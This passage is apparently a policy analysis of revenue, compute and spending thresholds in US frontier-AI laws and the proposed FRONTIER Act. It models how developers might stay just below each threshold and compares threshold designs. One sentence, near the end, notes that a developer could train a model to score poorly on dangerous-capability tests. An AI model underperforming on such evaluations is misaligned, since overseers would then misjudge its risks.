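A research laboratory that depends on a few large licences has an even easier way to stay below $500 million. Suppose it has $400 million in regular revenue and a company offers $120 million for a licence. If it delivers everything in December, it ends the year with $520 million. If it delivers half in December and half in January, and records half the revenue in each year, it has $460 million in both years, provided nothing else changes. At an interest rate of 10%, waiting a month for the second $60 million costs about $500,000, but the laboratory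 avoids $10 million in duties without losing a customer.

A laboratory like this might also care more about secrecy than about sales. But it would only have a reason to hold revenue down if its revenue were near $500 million. A research-first developer with $20 million in revenue already has the lighter duties, and there may be no slow-growing frontier developer with $480 million now. One could appear if the industry's growth slows, because a developer's chance of having a year in the range is 3.6% if its revenue triples every year and 22% if it grows by 20% a year.

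A developer that stayed small for years would also risk the legislature lowering the threshold. *More on SB 53* advises firms to assume that the exemption "will narrow or vanish as soon as the political will exists". The essay is hostile to the law, but the advice is sensible, given that the California State Assembly was considering a $100 million threshold as late as July 2025. If legislators lowered the threshold, a developer that had turned away customers to stay below $500 million would have lost them for nothing, while one that had only split a licence payment would have lost very little.

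### Large companies outside AI

For companies already far above $500 million in revenue, the law can affect only whether they train a frontier model. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above that figure in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. The essay argues that the law discourages these companies from building their own frontier models because the heavier duties would apply to them immediately.

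The effect is probably small, because training costs so much more than complying. The Future Society estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost nearly €2 billion. Even if that cost has since fallen by 90%, it would still be about €200 million. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would stop only a project that was barely worth starting. The essay concedes that companies outside AI will almost certainly license a model, with or without the law, because building one is expensive and technically difficult.

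The deterrent would affect more companies if the duties also applied to those that adapt a licensed model. According to the essay, a company that customises another developer's model has no obligations under SB 53. A reader disputes this in a comment below the essay. The definition counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, and the reader asks why a company that fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to include both. If a court agreed with the reader, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could become a large frontier developer by adapting a licensed model, so it might use the model unchanged instead.

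## Staying below the computing threshold instead

A bank with $20 billion in revenue can't get its revenue below $500 million, but it can stay outside the three state laws by never training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has less reason to stay below this computing threshold, because crossing it would bring only the lighter duties.

### What counts toward the total

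Each model has its own computing total, which includes the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results on practice tasks). The National Law Review notes that California's test covers both integer and floating-point operations, the two main ways chips handle numbers.

A developer's plans also matter. The definition of a frontier developer on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes any developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. So a company seems to become a frontier developer on the first day of a run it plans to take past 10^26, and cancelling the run halfway might not undo that.

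Developers count the operations used in training themselves because only they have the records. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed it achieves, times the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Outsiders may know how many chips a company has bought, but they rarely know how long it used them to train one model or how efficiently they ran. If outsiders assume the chips ran at 40% of top speed and the true figure is 30%, their estimate is a third too high.

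None of the laws requires developers to publish their computing totals. A company that estimates that its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations files nothing, so regulators have no figure to check.

### What stopping short would cost

A developer that limits its revenue loses the profit on the customers it turns away. One that limits its training gets a weaker model but spends less on computing. Nobody seems to have estimated the net loss, so the figures here are invented.

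Suppose 10^26 operations cost $200 million and each doubling of training adds the same amount of profit, before the cost of training. The developer would normally train until more operations no longer paid for themselves. If it planned x times 10^26 operations and stops at 10^26 instead, it loses

$200 million × (x ln x − x + 1).

| Planned operations | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|
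| 1.1 × 10^26 | $1 million |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $4 million |
| 1.33 × 10^26 | $10 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $77 million |
| 10^27 | $2.8 billion |

A developer loses little by trimming a training run slightly, because the last operations it planned were barely worth their cost. If the duties cost $10 million a year and the developer trains one large model a year, it gains by stopping just below the computing threshold when its planned run is up to a third above it. The same duties justified holding revenue down only for developers whose revenue would otherwise be up to 4% above $500 million.

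A developer is therefore more likely to have a year in which stopping below the computing threshold is worthwhile. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its projections that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the chance that one of a developer's yearly plans falls in the range is ln 1.33 / ln 4.6, or about 19%. For a developer whose revenue triples each year, the chance at the revenue threshold was 3.6%.

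Stopping wouldn't pay for long, though. A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations this year would plan about 5 × 10^26 next year, and stopping would then cost it about $800 million. The formula also leaves out competition. A developer that sells the best model could lose most of its customers by falling slightly behind, whereas a bank that wants a model for its own staff might hardly notice the difference.

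The bank also has more to gain by never crossing, because in California and New York a single frontier model makes it a frontier developer for good. At an interest rate of 10%, paying $10 million a year indefinitely is equivalent to paying $100 million now. To avoid that, a company that wanted only one such model could justify cutting it back from as much as 2.2 × 10^26 operations. (This is an upper limit, since the duties would probably cost less in years without a new model.)

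A developer that has already crossed the computing threshold gains much less by keeping its next model below it. Its company-wide duties continue whatever it trains next, so it avoids only the duties that come with each new frontier model.

### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic's recent models show that a developer can stay below 10^26 operations and still compete at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude had typically been too high. He attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, although he still considers computing power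 perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The figure seems comparable with the total in the state laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the original run.

Nothing in Kaplan's statement suggests that Anthropic was avoiding the law. He was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories limit their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Anthropic also supported SB 53, and its revenue is so large that it would make no sense to weaken a leading model to save $10 million a year.

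More efficient methods would produce the same pattern even if no developer were trying to avoid the threshold. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year needs 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. Developers usually use some of the saving to build more capable models, but those models can still fall below the threshold.

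Separate evidence suggests that methods have improved quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an independent evaluator, who sees gains in computing efficiency as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an older example, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anthropic didn't test them all under the same conditions, so the exact differences in score mean little. Still, reinforcement learning seems to have improved the models without a better pretraining run.

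Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. The state laws count the computing used for both, so shifting computing from one to the other wouldn't lower a developer's total.

If outsiders knew each model's total, they could start to separate avoidance from better methods. A developer avoiding the threshold would have no reason to go far below it, so its models should cluster at perhaps 9 × 10^25 operations, with few just above 10^26. Better methods would leave the totals more spread out. According to backslashN, Kaplan also said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, which is consistent with better methods.

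Comparing companies that had trained a frontier model before California passed its law with those that hadn't would also help. The first group had little to gain from training smaller models afterwards, while the second could still avoid the duties entirely. If training methods were the cause, computing totals should fall or level off in both groups. If totals stopped growing just short of 10^26 only at companies that had never crossed it, avoidance would be the better explanation, though a shortage of chips at smaller companies could produce a similar pattern.

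Training records could establish whether a particular developer stopped for legal reasons. If it did, the records would show that it ended a run while more training was still worth the cost and the chips were available. Its planning documents might even give 10^26 as the limit and the law as the reason.

### Models above 10^26

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, seven months before California's legislators finalized the text of SB 53. The claim that no model has passed that threshold, which Brookings repeats, is almost certainly wrong.

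In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be above the threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 in the slow scenario to about 80 in the fast one. It counted all versions built on one original training run as a single model. Kaplan said outsiders had overestimated how much computing was used to train Claude, so the true number could be lower.

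Other recent figures also put some models above the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November 2026 that leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks was arguing that a much lower threshold would burden smaller developers, so he had a reason to stress how far ahead the leaders were. Anthropic may also have passed 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only that "most" of its models were below it. In a reply to backslashN, a commenter guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

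Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models above a fixed line or raise the line over time. By Kaplan's figures, some of the most capable models are already below the line, which is the opposite problem. Both problems could occur at once if the biggest spenders keep training larger models while other developers match the previous year's best models with far less computing.

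### Counting rules that penalise safety work

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for closing gaps in how developers count computing power. The paper isn't about any particular law, and the state laws follow its advice only in part.

| Principle | State AI laws |
|---|---|
| Count everything a developer spends on developing a model | Count training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
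| Leave out free, openly available resources made by others | Unclear when a company builds on another developer's model |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | No exemption |
| Accept reasonable estimates | No set method |
| Require itemised reports that others can audit | No report on computing totals |
| Let cost and computing power each trigger duties separately | Computing power only; revenue matters only once a developer has passed that test |
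| Update thresholds and standards regularly | California reviews its definitions yearly, but only the Legislature can change them |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published narrower guidelines. Casper and colleagues argue that the guidelines would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They aren't neutral either, since one of them, Schreier, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the other two received funding from it.

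The exemption for safety work addresses a flaw in counting all computing toward the threshold. Suppose a developer has used 9.8 × 10^25 operations and wants to use another 4 × 10^24 to teach its model to refuse requests for help with crimes. The total would be 1.02 × 10^26, so the safety training would make the company a frontier developer. The company could avoid duties that cost $10 million a year by skipping that training and leaving the model less safe.

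Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if it didn't also make the model more capable. They would also exempt work such as removing child abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, and developers would have a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor can check.

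Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, in a proposal to limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They also want to exempt safety work, but they would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They suggest dropping the exemption if it proves too hard to apply.

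The case for exempting safety training from the state laws' computing thresholds is fairly weak. Counting it changes a company's status only if the company's total is already within a few percent of 10^26. An exemption would give every developer above the threshold a reason to relabel some of its training as safety training, and regulators would have to judge those claims without the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend.

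### The EU's lower line

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the state laws but uses nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for models with "systemic risks". Every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so if Epoch AI's main projection is right, the EU's threshold already covers more than about 30 notable models.

Staying below the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost a frontier laboratory far more. By the same invented formula, and assuming training costs are proportional to computation, a developer that planned to use 10^26 operations would lose about $280 million by stopping at the European threshold. Most companies that sell such models in Europe will therefore take on the EU's duties anyway, so they would save less by stopping at 10^26 to avoid the American laws. A bank that trains a model only for its American staff might not face the European duties,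 so it would save the full amount by stopping at 10^26.

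## Threshold designs that weaken the incentive to stay small

Any fixed threshold, whether of revenue or computing power, gives some firms a reason to stay just below it. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by redesigning the threshold, but every redesign also changes when or if some firms take on duties. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the exemption.

### When an exemption is worth its cost

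Start with firms that can't change their size. Suppose the duties cost each firm C a year and lower the harm it does from h₀ to h₁ per dollar of sales. Regulating a firm is worthwhile if the harm prevented is greater than C, which is true for firms with sales above

C / (h₀ − h₁).

If the duties cost $2 million and prevent 0.4 cents of harm per dollar, the threshold should be $500 million, where the harm prevented equals the cost. This is the fixed-cost argument for exempting small firms, and it implies that more expensive duties justify a higher threshold.

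The answer changes once firms can shrink to qualify. William Brock and David Evans's economic models of tiered regulation, published in 1985 and 1986, assumed that the government could observe each firm's type. If the government knew a firm's natural size, it could base the firm's duties on that, and the firm would gain nothing by producing less. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, assumes instead that the government can observe only how much a firm produces. Kaplow also points out that Brock and Evans modelled regulation as a tax on output, whereas most real rules require firms to do something.

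In Kaplow's model, raising the line has two effects. Firms already waiting at the line can grow a little, which earns them profit but also does harm. Some larger firms drop down to the line and escape the duties. At the best line, provided it leaves some firms regulated, the two effects balance:

N(m − h₀) = M(h₀T − h₁s)

N is the number of firms that keep their sales at the threshold T, and m is their average profit on the next dollar of sales. M is the number of firms that shrink to the threshold when it rises by a dollar, and s is their size before they shrink.

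Compliance cost doesn't appear in the formula because a firm that is only just willing to shrink saves as much in compliance as it gives up in profit, which leaves only the change in harm. In the earlier example, with a 20% margin and duties costing $2 million, the largest firm willing to stop at $500 million in sales would otherwise have $510 million. If the duties lower harm from 2 cents to 1.6 cents per dollar of sales, that firm does $8.2 million of harm when regulated and $10 million after it shrinks.

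With a constant margin and firms spread evenly around the line, Kaplow's condition simplifies to

T = C / (h₀ − h₁) − C/m.

The best threshold is therefore lower than it would be for firms that can't shrink, by exactly the width of the range in which firms are better off stopping. In the example, it is $490 million instead of $500 million.

If the duties prevented 25 cents of harm per dollar, more than the 20-cent margin, T in the formula would be negative at any compliance cost, so there should be no exemption. Kaplow proves more generally that the best exemption can be zero however expensive the duties are, because an exemption lets firms make sales that do more harm than they are worth.

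Shrinking can do some good in this model because a smaller firm does less harm. If the duties reduced harm per dollar of sales by less than about 2%, a firm that cut its sales from $510 million to $500 million would do less harm than if it had stayed large and complied. Kaplow concludes that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

That conclusion depends on harm rising with sales, which poorly describes catastrophic risk from AI, because a developer that turns away $10 million of business still has the same model. If each developer's expected harm didn't depend on its revenue, the formula wouldn't justify a revenue threshold at any level, because the duties would be worth their cost either for every frontier developer or for none. But a model with more customers probably creates somewhat more risk, and lawmakers may have other reasons to protect small firms, such as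 competition, which Kaplow leaves out.

Kaplow also shows that a government could let firms choose whether to comply with a regulation if it taxed each firm for exactly the harm it did, with a higher rate for firms that don't comply. Nobody can calculate such a tax for AI catastrophes, and a small developer couldn't pay for the damage afterwards. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits often work poorly against small firms because of this inability to pay.

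### Smaller steps and later duties

A law can spread its duties over several size thresholds instead of starting them all at one. Suppose duties costing $10 million a year all start at $500 million in sales, and firms have a 50% margin. Firms with natural sizes up to $520 million stay just below the threshold and give up $10 million in sales on average. If the law instead adds $2 million of duties at each of five thresholds from $500 million to $900 million, firms hold back only if their natural size is within $4 million above a threshold. These five ranges together are as wide as the original one, so about as many firms hold back, but each gives up only $2 million in sales on average. Total lost sales fall by 80%, and firms that find it hard to adjust their size may not hold back at all for such a small saving.

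The drawback is weaker coverage in between, because a developer with $650 million in revenue would have only two of the five sets of duties. The steps can also add up. Kaplow quotes research on Portugal in which many small costs, rather than one large barrier, together discouraged firms from growing. Steps also leave some incentive to stay below each line, and the American banks began to cluster below the new $100 billion threshold.

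Fees are easier to phase in than duties such as audits, because half an audit may be of little use. A state could fund its AI office by charging developers 0.1% of their revenue above $500 million. A developer with $501 million in revenue would pay $1,000, and one with $5 billion would pay $4.5 million. The fee would then rise gradually from zero at the threshold (a kink) instead of jumping (a notch).

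Phasing in duties after a firm crosses a threshold weakens the incentive to stay small by less than it might seem. Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year, and a developer that crosses in 2027 has a quarter of them in 2028, half in 2029, three-quarters in 2030 and all of them from 2031. Delaying the crossing by a year saves it $2.5 million in each of those four years, or $10 million in total. If all the duties began in 2028, the delay would save the same $10 million, but all in that year. At an interest rate of 10%, the phase-in reduces the present value of waiting from $9.1 million to $7.9 million. The main benefit of a phase-in is that it gives newly covered developers time to write a framework and hire an auditor.

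### Longer look-back periods

Averaging revenue over three years makes a single unusual year matter less. The laboratory with $400 million in regular revenue and a $120 million licence deal would average $440 million, so it would have no reason to split the payment between December and January. Delaying sales would also be less effective, because a developer would have to move $30 million out of the three-year period to lower its average by $10 million.

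But an average lags behind a growing company's revenue. A developer with revenue of $60 million, $180 million, $540 million and $1.62 billion in four successive years passes $500 million in the third year by the state test, but its three-year average doesn't pass that level until the fourth.

France went much further with the PACTE law of 2019. Since 2020, many duties tied to the 50-employee threshold, including profit sharing, apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row, and a year below 50 restarts the count. At an interest rate of 10%, a five-year delay lowers the present value of a permanent duty's cost by about 38%. A firm that isn't sure its growth will last can hire a fiftieth worker without taking on these duties straight away.

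However, the restart gives a firm in its fifth year above the line a new incentive to drop to 49 employees for one year, because it then gains five more years without the duties. Under a similar rule with a $500 million line, an AI developer facing duties of $10 million a year could save $50 million by staying below the line for one year. At a 50% margin, it could turn away up to $100 million in sales before the lost profit exceeded the savings, compared with $20 million under the present rule. Only a slow-growing developer would still be close enough to the line by its fifth year to do this.

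It is hard to tell how French firms have responded. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not owe the delayed duties before 2025, and the pandemic disrupted hiring in the first years. The law also based the headcount on payroll declarations, where it is much harder to understate than on a tax return. If fewer firms cluster at 49 employees, the reason could be the five-year rule or more accurate counting.

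A delay also does more harm when the duties are meant to prevent a catastrophe. French workers who wait five years for a share of profits lose some income. If an AI developer's revenue tripled every year and first passed $500 million in 2027, at $540 million, a five-year rule would exempt the developer until 2032. Its revenue in 2031 would be about $44 billion, and by 2032 it might have released several generations of frontier models without an audit.

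### Moving lines and firmer measures

With inflation of 2.5% a year, a fixed threshold of $500 million would be worth only about $390 million in today's money after ten years. Indexing the threshold to prices stops inflation from pushing firms over it, so a firm below it that grows no faster than prices can stay below without limiting its growth. The drawback is that the figure changes every year and is harder to remember. Inflation is also a poor guide to setting a threshold for AI, because better training methods let companies with less money build dangerous models, which would be a reason to lower the threshold over time.

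Lawmakers can also base a threshold on a measure that firms find hard to hold down, or on one closer to the harm. California's cap-and-trade programme, which makes large emitters pay for their greenhouse gases, exempts firms below an emissions threshold. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Oumarou (2024) found that 40% of firms qualify and that many cluster near the threshold. Firms adjust this measure too, but a firm that does so honestly emits less, whereas an AI developer that turns away customers to stay small does not make its model safer.

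The remaining option is to have no size exemption. A frontier developer has already paid for at least one very large training run. If that run cost $200 million, as assumed earlier, duties costing $10 million would add 5% to the cost in the year of the run, and duties costing $2 million would add 1%. Most companies that can train such a model can afford that, but this could change if computing gets much cheaper. The burden would fall hardest on a non-profit or academic group that trained one model and had no sales to pay for yearly audits afterwards.

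### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress combines several of these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). ArcaMax reports that the draft set the threshold for large frontier developers at $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, the same figure and period as in the state laws.

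A shorter bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), replaced the draft in July. It keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts frontier developers into three tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development. Both figures are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| | Every frontier developer | Large | Very large |
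|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Added duties | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

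A developer enters a tier only if it meets both tests, and it still has all the duties of the tiers below. In the large tier, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. In the top tier, a federally licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough.

The bill tests each developer on the first day of every month, so developers can't stay below a threshold just by managing their year-end figures. Delaying a $10 million invoice from December to January would postpone a developer's new status by a month at most. The long look-back period doesn't delay entry into a tier much either, because the bill uses totals instead of averages. It does delay exit, since a developer that spent $1 billion on AI in one year and then stopped could remain classified as large for up to three years.

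A developer would have 90 days after first qualifying as large to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register, though none of these duties would begin until at least a year after the bill became law. Developers in the top tier would also have 90 days, but their duties couldn't begin until a year after the government had licensed a verifier with room for new clients.

Developers in the lowest tier would face stronger enforcement than under the state laws. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer, whatever its size, to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer crossing into the large tier would therefore take on more duties but would already be exposed to fines, unlike one crossing the $500 million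 threshold under the state laws.

The definition of AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, and companies can't lower the figure by spreading a cost over several years in their accounts. Because security and evaluation count, a developer that had spent $995 million could be classed as large after spending another $5 million on protecting its model weights or testing for dangerous abilities. Leaving those costs out would give developers a reason to relabel other spending as security or evaluation, as a safety exemption from the computing threshold would.

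Spending may also be easier to trim than revenue. Suppose the duties cost $30 million over three years, and AI spending as a whole follows the formula used earlier for shortening a training run, in which the last dollars spent bring in barely more than they cost. A developer planning to spend between $1 billion and about $1.25 billion over those three years would then gain by stopping just below $1 billion. A developer whose spending was growing quickly would pass through that range within months.

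The bill's definition of an affiliate covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control, which looks like a drafting error. Under a literal reading, a large company that directly owned a laboratory might not count as its affiliate, and could then keep its own spending out of the total.

### Three developers under each test

Suppose the bill is in force and three invented companies have each trained a frontier model.

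The first is a fast-growing company that sells access to its model. It earns $60 million in 2027, $180 million in 2028 and $540 million in 2029, and spends $150 million, $450 million and $1.35 billion on AI in those years. If it spends evenly within each year, its cumulative AI spending passes $1 billion in April 2029. It becomes large on May 1 and has until July 30 to publish a framework. Under the state laws, it becomes large on January 1, 2030, five months after that deadline.

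The second is a research laboratory that spends $4 billion a year from investors and earns $10 million a year from a few small contracts. After three years, it has spent $12 billion, enough for the top tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has earned only $30 million.

The third is a bank with $20 billion in yearly revenue that spends $300 million on training one model for its own staff. The state laws treat it as large immediately, but the bill leaves it in the lowest tier because it has spent less than $1 billion.

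| Status at the start of 2030 | State laws and June draft | July bill | July bill, if either test were enough for the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing seller | Large | Large | Large |
| Research laboratory | Not large | Not large | Very large |
| Bank | Large | Not large | Very large |

### Both tests or either one

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls the rule behind the research laboratory's result a loophole. A company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue and still avoid the strictest tier. King proposes counting a developer as "very large" if it passes either the revenue or the spending test.

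A law that covers developers who exceed either of two thresholds is harder to avoid than one that covers only those who exceed both, because a developer has to keep both figures down to stay exempt. If the law requires both, a developer can avoid it by holding down whichever figure is cheaper to reduce, as European companies could when they shrank their assets to publish less.

The revenue test for the large tier is particularly easy to stay under because it is so low. Suppose a laboratory that has spent over $1 billion earns a steady $30 million a year, or $90 million over 36 months. To keep that total to $50 million, it would have to turn away about $13 million in sales a year, giving up $6.7 million in profit at a 50% margin. If the duties cost $10 million a year, it would come out ahead. A start-up that hoped to grow quickly would be foolish to do this, but a laboratory funded by its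 investors might hardly miss the sales. King's change applies only to the top tier, so it wouldn't affect this laboratory unless its spending reached $10 billion.

The weakness of King's proposal is that an "either" test would put the bank, with its $60 billion in revenue over 36 months, in the same tier as the leading AI companies because of one $300 million model. The same would happen to any large retailer or hospital system that trained one frontier model. Requiring companies to meet both tests limits the strictest duties to those that are both rich and heavily committed to AI, which was the sponsors' aim. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

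The sponsors also had reason to keep the top tier small. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry had already objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". There may be few licensed verifiers at first, and adding banks to the list would leave them less time for the companies with the most dangerous models.

This bill treats models in internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, so having few users is a weak reason to regulate a laboratory without customers more lightly. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a developer can lose control of one before selling anything. The lowest tier's incident reports and the emergency orders would still apply to the research laboratory, but nobody outside it would regularly check its safeguards.

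A test based on AI spending alone would avoid both problems, putting the research laboratory in the top tier and leaving the bank in the lowest. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI in three years can also pay for an audit, whether the money comes from customers or investors. The main drawback is that a developer would only have to hold down its AI spending to stay below the threshold, and it may lose little by cutting the last few dollars.

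### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The review would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. These are usually a reason to lower the computing threshold, so the Under Secretary could find that it was too high and have no power to lower it.

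King objects to this limit and wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the computing threshold in either direction. The Claude models that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 operations strengthen this objection. King would also let a model qualify by scoring high on tests of dangerous abilities, regardless of the computing power used. Such scores indicate potential harm more directly than any measure of size, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

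The case for allowing only increases is that developers can plan around a rule that won't suddenly tighten, and that Congress alone decides whether to regulate more companies. California's legislators likewise kept that decision for themselves, but the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027, can go in either direction. In June 2025, an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 was sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's general size and preferred computing power combined with other measures.

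The federal bill could make the state thresholds less important. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause targets statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether those three existing laws would survive.

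Congress seems unlikely to settle the matter soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 and lists no later action. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a committee to debate and amend it in September, and wanted to add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
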